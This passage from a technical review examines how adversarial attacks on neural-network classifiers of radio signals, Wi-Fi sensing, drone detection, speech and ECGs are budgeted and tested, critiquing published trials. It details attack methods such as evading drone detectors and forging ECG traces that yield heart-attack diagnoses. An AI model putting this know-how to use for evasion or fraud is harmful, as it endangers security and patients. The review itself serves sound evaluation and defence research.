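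Their second test uses the entropy of the network's output probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread across several classes. It separated attacked from clean signals far more clearly than the first test, with a p-value of about 4 in a million for QAM16 from 50 recordings. They expected real channels to disturb this statistic but didn't test that.

Both tests detect a shift in a whole set of recordings but don't identify which recording the attacker changed. Neither was evaluated against an adaptive attack, such as one whose loss includes a term that keeps the PAPR and the entropy near their usual values.

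### Plausible patterns in Wi-Fi sensing

Requiring perturbations to look plausible can change a result far more than hardware limits do. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) attacked six networks in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi Sensing*, an earlier version of the Wi-Fi evaluation discussed above. The networks' inputs are amplitudes of channel state information, which is the receiver's measurement of how the channel alters each frequency on each antenna over time. Real measurements vary smoothly because neighbouring frequencies fade together and a moving person changes the channel gradually, but an ordinary perturbation lacks this smoothness.

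They impose the pattern after every step of PGD:

1. **Frequency.** They multiply δ by a matrix whose entries state how strongly each pair of frequencies should be correlated. One version uses exp(−(2πτ|f_i − f_j|)²), where f_i and f_j are the two frequencies and τ measures how far the echoes are spread out in time.
2. **Time.** They smooth δ over successive packets with a bell-shaped average.
3. **Antennas.** They mix the values for different antennas so that their correlation resembles that of clean recordings.
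4. **Energy.** They rescale δ to the full L2 budget.

A further penalty applies when the perturbed recordings, taken as a group, have a different distribution from the clean ones. The table gives average success rates over PSRs of −40, −20 and −10 dB:

| Dataset | Task | Training and test recordings | PGD | PGD with the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT-HAR | 7 activities | 3,977 and 996 | 57.4% | 0.2% |
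| NTU-HAR | 6 activities | 936 and 264 | 47.6% | 0.2% |
| NTU-HID | 14 people, by gait | 546 and 294 | 33.8% | 1.0% |

Even at −10 dB, the constrained attack succeeded at most 5% of the time. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that physical constraints "almost entirely neutralized" the attacks and provide a natural defence.

Their results for universal perturbations cast doubt on this. At −10 dB, one perturbation for all inputs succeeded 48.3% of the time without limits and 22.4% with the correlation steps. Success fell to 0.8% only when they also averaged the updates over batches of recordings, which is a choice of search method rather than a physical requirement.

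An attacker who tailors the perturbation to each input could always use the universal one instead, so tailored attacks should succeed at least 22.4% of the time under the same limits. PGD succeeded at most 5% of the time. Part of the gap may come from the extra penalty, which applied only to PGD, and the PGD averages seem to be for targeted attacks, which are harder. But PGD probably also failed to find perturbations that would have worked.

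The repeated smoothing is a likely cause. The first three steps aren't true projections, because applying them again smooths the perturbation further. Over 100 rounds of smoothing and rescaling, the perturbation drifts towards whichever pattern the smoothing weakens least, regardless of the network's gradient. If each gradient step is a tenth of the budget long, as the stated step size suggests, it can only partly counteract this drift. A better method would define the allowed patterns once, for instance as all combinations of a few dozen smooth shapes, and use PGD to adjust their weights.

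It is also unclear which attacker the limits describe. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes assume a compromised platform where the attacker edits the processed measurements just before they enter the network. This attacker can write any values, so the limits matter only if something checks whether the measurements are plausible, and the evaluation includes no such check.

The choice of limits affects whether an owner would use adversarial training, because one who trusted the constrained figures would see no reason to accept the loss of accuracy it can cause. Adversarial training against unrestricted PGD at −20 dB reduced the attack's success rate to between 8 and 12% for the three larger networks, with little or no loss of performance on clean data. For the three small networks, the success rate fell to between 18 and 26%, but on UT-HAR their average F1 score on clean data (a measure of accuracy that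 accounts for uneven classes) dropped from about 94% to 75%.

### Bit errors at the intended receiver

A sender that hides its modulation from an eavesdropper must also keep the message readable by its own receiver. The bit error rate (BER) is the share of transmitted bits that this receiver gets wrong. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller defined an imperceptible perturbation as one that the receiver can filter out or correct, so that the BER stays close to normal. This definition reflects how much perturbation the sender's own link can tolerate, but not whether an eavesdropper would notice it.

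The eavesdropper's accuracy is best plotted against the BER, as Flowers and colleagues did, with one curve for each perturbation strength and one for no attack. Each point on a curve corresponds to a different SNR. The curve without an attack serves as a baseline, because a sender can also confuse an eavesdropper by transmitting more weakly, though this causes more bit errors. A perturbation is worthwhile only if it lowers the eavesdropper's accuracy further than weaker transmission does at the same BER.

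For BPSK with the signal 8 dB above the perturbation, the sender needed about 2 dB more transmit power to restore the BER it had at an SNR of 10 dB without an attack. This seems to exclude the perturbation's own power, which would add another 0.6 dB. With the signal only 4 dB above the perturbation, restoring the BER took about 4 dB more power. For QPSK, bringing the accuracy below 20% also required about 4 dB more power.

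The other two modulations did worse. When the signal was 8 dB or less above the perturbation, 8PSK had bit errors even without noise. Without noise, QAM16 had a BER of about 16% at 4 dB and about 25% at 0 dB. At these strengths, the perturbation often hurt the intended receiver more than the eavesdropper, and for the same BER, the eavesdropper was less accurate when the sender used no perturbation.

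The spacing of the symbols explains most of this. If the average symbol energy is 1, the distance from a symbol to the nearest decision boundary is 1 for BPSK, 0.71 for QPSK, 0.38 for 8PSK and 0.32 for QAM16. A perturbation 8 dB below the signal has an amplitude of about 0.40 per symbol. If most of it passes the receiver's filter, it can push an 8PSK symbol across a boundary on its own, but not a QPSK symbol. BPSK is also more robust because its receiver ignores the Q values, where FGSM puts half of its power.

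Error-correcting codes, which Flowers and colleagues didn't simulate, would repair some of these errors but lower the data rate. Keeping the perturbation in band increases the errors, because the intended receiver's filter then no longer removes any of it. *Dual-Domain Constraints* reports no BER, so the perturbations that succeeded against the eavesdropper may also have caused many errors at the intended receiver.

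### Designing the perturbation around the receiver

A sender can reduce this drawback if its receiver knows the perturbation and subtracts it. For that case, *Adversarial Filters for Secure Modulation Classification* (2020) describes how to divide a fixed transmit power. The sender gives the message just enough power to meet the receiver's minimum SNR and uses the rest for the perturbation.

Suppose the total received power is 20 times the noise power and the receiver needs an SNR of 10. If the receiver can subtract the perturbation perfectly, the sender can split its power equally between the message and the perturbation, for a PSR of 0 dB. If the receiver has to treat the perturbation as extra noise, the message needs 19.1 times the noise power, which leaves 0.9 times for the perturbation and lowers the PSR to −13 dB.

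Subtraction requires the receiver to scale the known perturbation to match the signal's loss in transit. The same paper therefore proposes an alternative: the sender passes its signal through a digital filter that misleads the eavesdropper, and the receiver applies the inverse filter. A fixed linear filter can't create frequencies that the signal lacks, so the filtered signal stays in band. But the inverse filter amplifies noise at the frequencies the first filter weakened.

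The method in McClintick's *Securing Physical Layer Passband Signals Via Machine Learning* (2021) needs no cooperation from the receiver. Its "constructive" constraint allows only changes that reinforce the transmitted signal. For QPSK, this pushes symbols away from the decision boundaries, and the perturbation didn't raise the BER at any strength. But it fooled the eavesdropper less often than ordinary FGSM with the same energy. By the linear estimate, an attack confined to half of the values loses 3 dB. The constraint would also need to change for QAM16, because pushing an inner symbol outwards moves it towards its neighbour.

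McClintick also tested FGSM perturbations limited to the signal's bandwidth. An in-band version without the constructive constraint was the most effective of the attacks he compared on QPSK at an SNR of 0 dB, because the receiver's filter removed none of its energy.

### Limits that flatter the defender

A tester who wants a network to look safe can keep adding limits until every attack fails. The limits may also be wrong, for instance if an eavesdropper uses a wider filter than the tester assumed. The Wi-Fi results show that a badly imposed limit can also make the search for a perturbation fail, so that the network looks robust only because the search failed.

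Omitting the limits is also a problem, because an unconstrained test may give the attacker power that any receiver would filter out. It makes sense to report results with and without the limits for the same network, signals and PSR, adding one limit at a time to show which ones matter. The baseline Gaussian noise should pass through the same limits.

When only the constrained attack fails, testers should report what enforces the limit. A filter in the receiver applies to every attacker who transmits, but an attacker can overcome a limit on peak power by buying a bigger amplifier.

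## Testing over the air with real radios

A simulation includes only the limits and distortions that the tester thought of. Real radios add the ones the tester missed, such as oscillator drift or a receiver that changes its gain when a new signal appears. A successful trial shows that an attacker can deliver a harmful perturbation with at least one set of equipment in at least one place.

A failed trial shows much less than a successful one. The search for a perturbation may have been poor, or the antenna may have been in an unlucky spot, and nobody can try every waveform in every position. Trials are also hard to repeat. Gazit and colleagues recorded signals with and without an attack back to back because they couldn't reproduce a transmission's timing and phase.

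Papers sometimes use "over the air" for simulated transmissions that involve no antenna. Kim and colleagues use the phrase in a title, but their channel is simulated, and Flowers and colleagues also use it for simulated transmissions.

### Replayed signals on an early testbed

Most trials use software-defined radios, which transmit waveforms supplied by a computer and record the signals they receive. Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues say in *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning* (2022) that they were the first to report such experiments with these radios. A 2020 preprint of the work, *Hacking the Waveform*, already contained the main result.

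In one experiment, the radios' antennas hung from the ceiling of an office of about 200 square metres. A neural network learned to tell apart five radios of the same model, all sending the same Wi-Fi signal, and identified 59% of transmissions correctly. Five other radios were then used to impersonate the legitimate ones. They succeeded 20% of the time with their own waveforms, the chance level for five devices, and only 30% of the time when they replayed samples that an eavesdropping radio had recorded from the legitimate transmitters.

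The replayed recordings contained no adversarial perturbation, so the 30% measures the success of imitation alone. Even a perfect copy would have succeeded only about 59% of the time, because the network recognised the originals only that often. Restuccia and colleagues attribute the low rate to the channel. But their receiver corrected for the channel before classifying, and a replayed signal also carries traces of the eavesdropper's receiver and the attacker's transmitter. The network had learned to detect such traces, so they may have lowered the rate more than the channel did.

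Restuccia and colleagues then trained a second network to design a digital filter for the attacker's signal, using only the classifier's outputs. With a small limit on the change, the classifier assigned every signal to one device. The attack succeeded 79% of the time when the limit was ten times larger, and 97% of the time when it was a hundred times larger and the filter had 20 coefficients.

The paper describes the distortion as minimal because the average filter coefficients stayed below 1. This is weak support, because a filter that passes the signal unchanged and adds a delayed copy at half the amplitude creates a perturbation with a quarter of the signal's power, a PSR of −6 dB. It is also unclear from the paper whether the radios transmitted the filtered signals or software applied the filter to recordings, so the 97% and 30% figures may not be comparable.

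### A modulation classifier and two radios

Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, transmitted their perturbations over the air. The target network classified 24 modulations from windows of 1,024 samples and had been trained only on simulated signals. The attacker had full knowledge of the network and added a precomputed perturbation to its own transmission, using either one perturbation for all signals or one for each modulation. Rotating the training signals by random phases while computing the perturbation was crucial for success over a real channel.

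One radio transmitted at 5 GHz to another 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 metres) away. An extra test at 16 feet had no line of sight. At 4 feet, accuracy was 5.4% lower than in simulation for clean signals and 3.7% lower for attacked ones. If these are percentage points, the drop in accuracy caused by the attack was only 1.7 points smaller over the air than in simulation. Without the clean transmissions, a reader might have blamed the attack for errors that came from training on simulated data.

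Beyond 4 feet, accuracy changed by less than 1%, with or without the attack, but the trial doesn't show how far away the attack would still work. The received signal became 11.8 dB weaker, but the PSR stayed the same, as it does whenever a sender alters its own signal. The transmitted examples also had little noise, with an SNR above 25 dB. In Sandler and colleagues' simulations, enough noise added after the perturbation eliminated the effect of both kinds of precomputed perturbation.

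As controls, Sandler and colleagues transmitted Gaussian noise and a copy of the perturbation with its samples in random order, both at the same strength as the perturbation. Neither lowered accuracy much, which is good evidence that the perturbation lowered accuracy because of its shape. With the perturbation 14 dB below the signal, the average bit error rate was less than 1% higher than with equal-power noise. However, their receiver found the timing and phase by comparing the received signal with the whole transmitted signal. An ordinary receiver doesn't have the transmitted signal, so its error rates may differ.

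Sandler and colleagues also tried a separate emitter with a random delay, and report that the attack became only moderately weaker. One radio both sent and received the signal through separate antennas, while the other sent the perturbation. They left frequency errors out of the study's scope, so a cable kept the two radios' clocks in step throughout. At 5 GHz and 10 million samples per second, a mismatch of two parts per million would rotate the perturbation by a full turn relative to the signal within one window. The trial doesn't show whether the attack would work without the cable.

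### Drone detectors

Gazit and colleagues' trial didn't have this weakness, since nobody could wire the emitter's clock to a commercial drone. The attacker operates one drone and wants a detector to miss it while still reporting other drones nearby. The emitter loops a perturbation waveform of about half a millisecond. During training, Gazit and colleagues shifted this waveform by random delays and penalised any change in the detector's scores for the other drones.

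The design also makes the attack less sensitive to frequency errors. Each row of the spectrogram covers 120 kHz, so a mismatch of ten parts per million at 2.45 GHz moves the perturbation by only a fifth of a row.

The software tests covered attacks on five detectors at a PSR of −10 dB. Detectors were scored by average precision, which summarises detection over all confidence thresholds and has a maximum of 1. For the Mavic 2 Zoom drone, the score was at least 0.90 without an attack. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector lowered it to 0.08 or less, and a single waveform trained on substitutes for all five detectors lowered it to between 0.23 and 0.54. Gaussian noise of the same power had almost no effect.

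Over the air, they report results for the second waveform. The attacker therefore knew the detectors' designs but not their weights or training data. The emitter's power was meant to match the level used in software. The table gives the range over the five detectors:

| Distance from receiver | Target missed, no attack | Target missed, attack | Other drones missed, no attack | Other drones missed, attack |
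|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.4–3.9% | 71.5–100% | 2.3–14.7% | 2.9–6.9% |
| 5 m | 0.2–5.2% | 90.7–100% | 1.7–9.4% | 3.7–16.0% |
| 7 m | 1.3–9.6% | 87.5–100% | 1.1–12.3% | 3.3–18.3% |

In 11 of the 15 combinations of detector and distance, the detector missed at least 99% of the target's signals. This result is not necessarily stronger than the software result, because the two scores measure different things. Over the air, a detection with confidence below 0.4 counted as a miss, whereas in the software test it still contributed to average precision.

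The received power might also have differed from the plan. Gazit and colleagues give no measured PSR for the three distances. If the emitter stayed in place at constant power while the drone moved from 3 to 7 metres, the PSR would have risen by about 7 dB. That would fit the one large shortfall, a result of 71.5% for a single detector at 3 metres, compared with 100% at 5 and 7 metres. If the emitter moved with the drone, the PSR would have stayed the same. Gazit and colleagues also tested noise only in software, so the trial can't show how much of the effect any transmission of the same power would have produced.

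Gazit and colleagues say that detection of the other drones degraded by at most 18.3%, but that figure is the highest miss rate under attack. The miss rate rose by at most 12 percentage points. The Faster R-CNN detector missed fewer of the other drones under attack at every distance. The attack is unlikely to have improved detection, so conditions probably changed between recordings, and differences of several points are weak evidence that the attack had an effect.

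The experiments involved four drone types, but the published over-the-air results cover only the Mavic 2 Zoom. The attack might have been less effective against another type, since in software the same kind of attack left two of the five detectors with average precisions of 0.90 and 0.92 on the Mavic Pro. All the drones were idling, and the trial took place in one office.

### A router that hides people's movements

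In the newest trial, *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, 2026), a router protects privacy by misleading a device that recognises activities from Wi-Fi signals. The router alters only the known training signal at the start of each packet. The receiving device uses this signal to measure the channel, so the perturbation distorts what the device infers about the room.

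The router has no information about the device's neural network, the length of its input window or its sampling rate. It computes each perturbation from the last five channel measurements, using a policy trained on attacks against a substitute network. "Zero knowledge" refers only to the target system, because the method still requires labelled recordings of the activities to be hidden.

The over-the-air test used two radios with two antennas each, in the setting where six volunteers had earlier performed five activities. Computing a perturbation took 0.6 milliseconds, well within the 20 milliseconds available. The attack performed much as it had offline, and slightly better at low power. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues attribute the small differences to hardware effects missing from the offline tests. At a stated PSR of −4 dB, the attack cut recognition accuracy by more than half while 99.7%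 of packets still arrived correctly, falling to 96.3% at −3 dB.

The paper defines PSR as a ratio of average amplitudes instead of powers and doesn't give the formula it used to convert the ratio to decibels. If it used the usual formula for amplitudes, −4 dB means that the perturbation has about 40% of the training signal's power. If it applied the formula for powers to amplitudes, the perturbation has only about 16% of that power (−8 dB). Either way, the perturbation is strong compared with most radio attacks, although it affects only a small part of each packet. The trial didn't include random noise of equal power as a comparison, so it can't show how much of the harm comes from the perturbation's design and how much any distortion of the training signal would cause.

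The packet results also show why a test should report more than the bit error rate. At −4 dB, 0.03% of bits were wrong. If those errors had been spread evenly over packets of 8,000 bits, only 9% of packets would have arrived intact. Instead, the errors clustered in a few packets whose channel measurement had gone badly wrong. (The published figures don't quite fit together. If the 3.7% of packets lost at −3 dB each had about half their bits wrong, the bit error rate would be roughly 30 times the reported 0.06%.)

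### Identifying LoRa transmitters over several months

The transmitted trials used few devices and don't show whether an attack keeps working for months. The 2025 study of LoRa identification by Ma and colleagues covers 20 transmitters and five months of recordings, but no radio transmitted the perturbations. The study therefore tests only whether an attack carries over to new days and devices.

At a PSR of −16 dB, one universal perturbation misled the convolutional network on 83.8% of packets in August 2022, and the rate fluctuated around the same value on five days in the following December and January.

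The attacker's reaction time mattered more. The classifier uses a preamble of eight identical symbols, each lasting about a millisecond with Ma and colleagues' settings. They assume that the attacker needs the first two symbols to detect the packet and align its perturbation, plus a delay of up to a millisecond, so the perturbation covers between 63% and 75% of the input. This attack was weaker than one covering the whole input, but extra power made up most of the difference. It was stronger than an unsynchronised attack, whereas Sadeghi and Larsson had found that random shifts hardly weakened their perturbation against a modulation classifier.

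The widely quoted figure of 81.7% comes from a test that combined these difficulties. The perturbation came from a recurrent network trained on the first ten devices, and the target was a convolutional network trained on the other ten. At a PSR of −18 dB, the late-starting perturbation misled it on 81.7% of packets. Noise of equal power was 81.3 percentage points less effective, so it caused almost no errors. (The paper's conclusion gives 80.5% for the combined test, a small discrepancy.)

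Ma and colleagues describe this attacker as having almost no prior knowledge of the target, but it knew the radio protocol and how the receiver prepares its input. Five of the first ten devices were also the same model as all ten of the target's devices, and the study used one type of receiver, two metres from the transmitters. An attacker with different equipment in another building might do worse. The 81.7% result comes from one of three substitutes, so it isn't typical for an unknown network. Ma and colleagues report only that the other two were more effective than noise.

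### What makes a trial weak evidence

None of these studies combines a transmitted perturbation, a transmitted noise control and a wide range of devices and places.

| Study | Perturbation sent by radio? | Setting | Equal-power noise control | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restuccia and colleagues, replay | No, plain recordings replayed | One office | None | 5 legitimate radios, 5 attackers |
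| Sandler and colleagues | Yes | 4 to 16 feet | Transmitted | 2 radios |
| Gazit and colleagues | Yes | One office, 3 distances | In software only | 1 drone type reported over the air |
| Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues | Yes | One room | None | 2 radios |
| Ma and colleagues | No, added in software | One office, 2 m | In software | 20 transmitters |

A cable can remove the effect a trial is supposed to test. If the cable carries the signal from transmitter to receiver, there are no echoes or fading. Ma and colleagues point out that an earlier study of transmitter identification collected its signals over wires. If the cable carries only a shared clock, the signal still travels through the air, but the frequency mismatch between the radios disappears. Long cables between a radio and its antenna, like those in Restuccia and colleagues' office, don't cause either problem.

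A single fixed room is one sample of the possible channels. If an attack works in all of three randomly chosen positions, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it works in at least 37% of positions. Ten successes out of ten would raise that figure to 74%. Indoors at 2.4 GHz, moving an antenna by a few centimetres can change how the echoes combine, so testing extra positions takes little effort, although it doesn't replace testing in a second building.

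Another weakness is measuring the perturbation's power at the wrong point, such as at a separate emitter's output instead of at the receiver. With the receiver's gain fixed, the tester can record the receiver's noise alone, then the signal and the perturbation separately. If their powers are 1, 101 and 11, subtracting the noise leaves 100 for the signal and 10 for the perturbation, so the PSR is −10 dB and the PNR is 10 dB. If the sender alters its own signal, a PSR measured at the transmitter is usually close enough.

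The noise control should go through the same antenna as the attack and arrive with the same power in the same frequency band. Shuffling the perturbation's samples, as Sandler and colleagues did, keeps the total power but tends to spread it over all frequencies, so a receiver's filter may remove more of the control than of the attack. Randomizing the phase of every frequency component instead keeps the power at each frequency and destroys only the waveform's shape. The tester should alternate clean, control and attack recordings many times so that a change in the room affects all three.

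When a test uses only a few devices, it is hard to tell a general weakness from a quirk of one radio. Even ten thousand packets from one drone don't show whether other drones would behave the same way. The target classifier should also be accurate before the attack. If it is right only 59% of the time, as in the replay experiment, an impostor's low success rate may reflect the classifier's own errors.

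To make a trial easier to repeat, the tester can transmit the perturbation alone, record it at the receiver, and add the recording to recorded clean signals. Other researchers can then run the same test on a new network without any radios. The sum contains the receiver's noise twice and leaves out overload and gain changes, so the tester should compare it with a few recordings in which the signal and perturbation arrived together.

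## Choosing budgets for sound, heart recordings and radar

A power limit suits radio because the attacker has to supply the power and nobody looks at the signal. People may hear an altered sound, and a doctor may read an altered heart recording. A radar's signal processing may weaken or reject a waveform that would otherwise fool its neural network. The tester therefore needs to know who or what receives the signal before choosing a limit.

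### Relative loudness

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, made a speech recogniser output any sentence they chose. Their target was DeepSpeech, a neural network that turns recorded speech into text, and they knew it fully. They measured the perturbation's loudness relative to the speech:

$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}$$

This figure is in decibels, but it compares two peaks instead of two powers, so it is an L∞ limit scaled to each recording. If the speech has a peak ten times its root-mean-square value and the perturbation changes every sample by the same maximum amount, a relative loudness of −31 dB is a PSR of −11 dB.

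Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings and chose ten target sentences for each. Every attack made the network transcribe exactly the target sentence. The perturbations averaged −31 dB relative to the original recording, roughly the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking, and 95% were between −45 and −15 dB. Making the network transcribe classical music as a chosen sentence required a louder perturbation of −20 dB. They fed the sound straight to the network, without a loudspeaker or microphone.

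Other audio papers state ε on the scale of 16-bit samples, which run from −32,768 to 32,767. *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defences for speech recognisers, lists earlier limits of 100 and 400. It starts its own attacks at 500, which it calls "fairly perceptible". The image limit of 8/255, applied to the full 16-bit range, would be about 2,056, or four times a perturbation that people can already hear. The effect of a fixed ε also depends on how loud the recording is. A limit of 500 is −36 dB relative to speech that peaks at 30,000, but −16 dB relative to speech that peaks at 3,000.

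### Masking

A loud tone can make quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called psychoacoustic masking. MP3 compression uses it to discard sounds that listeners would not hear. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) used MP3's hearing thresholds to shape a perturbation, and the sound quality improved greatly in a listening test.

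The formula in *Disappeared Command* (2022), another speech attack, estimates masking thresholds using the Bark scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as the ear separates them. At a tone's own position b on this scale, the threshold is 6.025 + 0.275b dB below the tone's level. A 70 dB tone at 1,000 Hz, or about 8.5 Bark, therefore hides sounds very close to it in frequency that are quieter than about 62 dB. A common approximation lowers the threshold by 27 dB for each Bark below the tone, so at 700 Hz, two Bark lower, the threshold is only about 8 dB.

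A perturbation of 50 dB is therefore inaudible beside the tone but about 40 dB above the threshold at 700 Hz, although its power is the same in both places. Neither a power limit nor a peak limit captures this difference. An L∞ attack also tends to spread faint noise over the whole recording, including the pauses, where no speech masks it.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used the masking threshold in place of a norm. They split the sound into overlapping frames of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds, and calculated the threshold θ(k) at each frequency k. Their penalty is the average over all frequencies of

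$$\max\{p_\delta(k)-\theta(k),\,0\}$$

where p_δ(k) is the perturbation's level in decibels. The attack first finds a perturbation within an L∞ limit that produces the target sentence. It then drops the limit and reduces the penalty while keeping the sentence, so the perturbation may grow wherever louder sounds cover it.

*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) likewise penalises only the part of the perturbation above the threshold. A penalty is weaker than a limit because the final perturbation can still exceed the threshold at some frequencies, so a test report should state by how much.

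Qin and colleagues compared their masked attack with Carlini and Wagner's on Lingvo, a newer speech recogniser. Both attacks always produced the target sentence. Listeners who heard one clip at a time reported noise in 19% of clean clips, 66% of clips made with the older attack and 23% of masked clips. When they heard a clean and a masked clip together, they picked the clean one as more natural 66% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. A masked perturbation can therefore go unnoticed in ordinary listening but still be detectable by someone who has the original.

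If software transcribes uploaded recordings and nobody listens to them, there is no reason to require that masking hide the perturbation. The file format and any automatic checks then set the limit.

### Echoes in a room

When a loudspeaker plays the altered speech, the microphone also records echoes from the walls, which act like the channel in radio. In Qin and colleagues' tests, the speech and perturbation come from the same loudspeaker, much like a transmitter-side attack. The room changes both by the same factor at each frequency, so the speech still largely masks the perturbation. If the perturbation came from a second loudspeaker, the two would no longer share this factor, and someone sitting beside that loudspeaker might hear the perturbation clearly.

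Qin and colleagues optimised their perturbations over 1,000 simulated rooms and tested them in 100 others:

| Attack | Exact target sentence in simulated rooms | Listeners who heard noise |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's | 0% | 66% |
| Masked | 0% | 23% |
| Optimised for echoes | 63% | 100% |
| Optimised for echoes, then masked | 50% | 83% |

The last two rows come from a separate listening test, in which only 6% of listeners heard noise in clean clips. Masking did little to hide an attack that could survive echoes. The 50% may also overstate the attack's success, because Qin and colleagues could make only 81% of the echo-resistant examples less audible while keeping them effective. If the 50% was measured only on those examples, the overall success rate is about 40%.

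Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their examples don't yet work fully through a real loudspeaker and microphone. Success rates against recognisers from 2018 and 2019 are also a poor guide to how well attacks work on current recognisers. The masking threshold is less dated because it depends on human hearing rather than on the network.

### Square edges in heart recordings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage over time. A smartwatch records one trace, called a lead, and a standard hospital ECG records twelve. Clinicians read the shape of the trace, so they can notice tiny changes in voltage.

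Under an L∞ limit, PGD often changes many samples by exactly +ε or −ε. The resulting perturbation is flat where neighbouring samples have the same sign and jumps by 2ε where the sign changes. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, used an ε of 10 microvolts, about a hundredth of the height of a typical heartbeat's main spike. Two clinicians still identified the altered trace in 95% of 100 pairs.

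Han and colleagues' answer was to optimise a smooth perturbation from the start:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\theta * K_i$$

Each K_i is a bell-shaped set of weights, from 5 to 19 samples wide, that averages neighbouring values of θ. PGD adjusts θ within the same limit ε, and because the weights in each set sum to 1, δ also stays within ε. The largest weight in the average of the five sets is 0.166, so neighbouring values of δ can differ by at most 2 × 0.166 × 10 = 3.3 microvolts, compared with 20 before smoothing.

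The smooth attack changed the network's answer on 74% of the test recordings that it had classified correctly. Clinicians identified the altered trace only 62% of the time, not much better than guessing. In a separate comparison of 250 pairs, they judged that the altered trace belonged to a different class in only 1.4%. A bound for an ECG has to keep experts from spotting the change, which the first comparison tests, and leave the diagnosis the same, which the second tests.

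*ECGadv* (2019) also supports measuring smoothness. Most people who compared altered traces found perturbations that minimised a smoothness measure less noticeable than those that minimised the L2 norm.

### When a larger budget changes the diagnosis

In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) argue that 10 microvolts is too little for an effective universal perturbation because heartbeats differ so much between patients. They allow 0.1 millivolts in the limb leads and chest lead V1, and 0.2 millivolts in chest leads V2 to V6. They also restrict the perturbation to frequencies below 15 Hz and smooth it over about 50 milliseconds. The 0.2 millivolt limit is 20 times that of Han and colleagues, or 26 dB higher.

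They compared two ways of imposing these limits: at every step of the search, or once at the end. The table gives the share of recordings whose classification changed:

| Network and dataset | Limits at every step | Limits at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network used to design the attack, PTB-XL | 82.5% | 80.3% |
| Residual network, PTB-XL | 58.1% | 16.6% |
| Convolutional network with transformer, PTB-XL | 31.0% | 34.8% |
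| Convolutional network, CPSC2018 | 29.2% | 25.3% |
| Convolutional network, Chapman-Shaoxing | 35.4% | 31.1% |

Filtering at the end would have made the residual network look much more robust than it was, just as ignoring the receiver's filter does in radio attacks. The order made little difference for the other networks and datasets.

The more serious problem is that the perturbation raises the ST segment, the stretch just after the main spike, which is why 90.2% of the successful attacks produced a diagnosis of heart attack. Clinical guidelines commonly treat a rise of 0.1 millivolts in most leads, or 0.2 millivolts in leads V2 and V3 for men aged 40 and over, as a sign of a heart attack. Jia and Liao chose almost exactly these limits. A cardiologist who saw only the altered trace might reach the same diagnosis as the network, much as a receiver might reasonably label an altered QPSK signal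 as 8PSK.

Jia and Liao count this as success because they intend to deceive the clinician as well. It is weak evidence about the network's robustness, however, because the network may have read a forged trace correctly. It also makes their defence results hard to interpret. Training on a mixture of PGD and SCAR examples gave 90.2% robustness against SCAR, but the network classified only 71.2% of clean recordings correctly. The robustness figure therefore seems to count all unchanged answers, right or wrong. A network could score well on this measure by ignoring the ST segment, which would be dangerous for real patients. Any such defence needs a separate check on recordings of genuine heart attacks.

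*CPR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) tested several defences against smoothed perturbations on PTB-XL. The attack lowered an undefended network's F1 score from 0.796 to 0.532. Training on the same type of attack raised the score under attack to 0.712, while the paper's own method and randomised smoothing both reached 0.632. With a denoising defence, the score was only 0.384. Jia and Liao explain that denoising leaves smooth perturbations in place, but this only explains why the defence didn't help, not why the score fell below the undefended network's. The paper doesn't give the ε behind these scores, so they can't be compared with results at 10 microvolts.

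*Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025), a study of children with congenital heart disease, limits the attack differently. One network compresses each ECG into a short list of numbers, the attack changes those numbers, and another network rebuilds the trace. The resulting waveforms tend to be plausible, but they can still show a different disease. The attack also can't produce any waveform that the second network can't output.

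### Who could alter a heart recording

Han and colleagues name three dangers: attacks on implanted devices such as pacemakers, biased clinical trials and altered insurance claims. The last two require only access to a file. A claimant may own the device that made the recording, and a trial's staff may handle thousands of recordings that no clinician reads individually. The abstract of the paper's published version, *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (*Nature Medicine*, 2020), urges particular care where someone has an incentive to cause a wrong classification.

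All of these people would have direct access to the data. They would need to keep a perturbation smooth only if somebody looks at the trace. Otherwise, they could submit another person's genuine recording, a substitution that no norm covers. Han and colleagues recommend certifying that data haven't changed since the device recorded them, which would stop both perturbation and substitution after recording.

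### Stored radar data and radar waves

A radar transmits pulses and measures their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to an object, and the shift in frequency gives its speed towards or away from the radar. A range-Doppler map shows the strength of the echoes for each combination of distance and speed.

As with a stored spectrogram, a pixel limit on an intruder who edits a stored map or radar image makes sense only if an analyst looks at the image or software checks its values. The attacks by Eilers and colleagues on satellite radar images, described earlier, are edits of this kind. Their results are relevant to protecting stored images but don't show what a jammer could do.

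When an attacker transmits a perturbation, the budget should limit the perturbation's power at the radar's antenna relative to the echo's. The echo travels out and back, so its power falls with the fourth power of distance, while the power from a transmitter on the target falls with the square. Each doubling of the distance therefore raises the PSR by 6 dB, even if the attacker's equipment stays the same.

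The radar's matched filter also changes the ratio of echo to perturbation. It compares the received signal with a copy of the transmitted pulse and adds up the energy that matches. A pulse lasting 20 microseconds with a bandwidth of 10 MHz gains a factor of 200, or 23 dB, over noise in the same band. A noise-like perturbation 20 dB below the echo at the antenna is then 43 dB below the echo's peak in the filter's output. The report should specify whether the budget applies before or after the filter.

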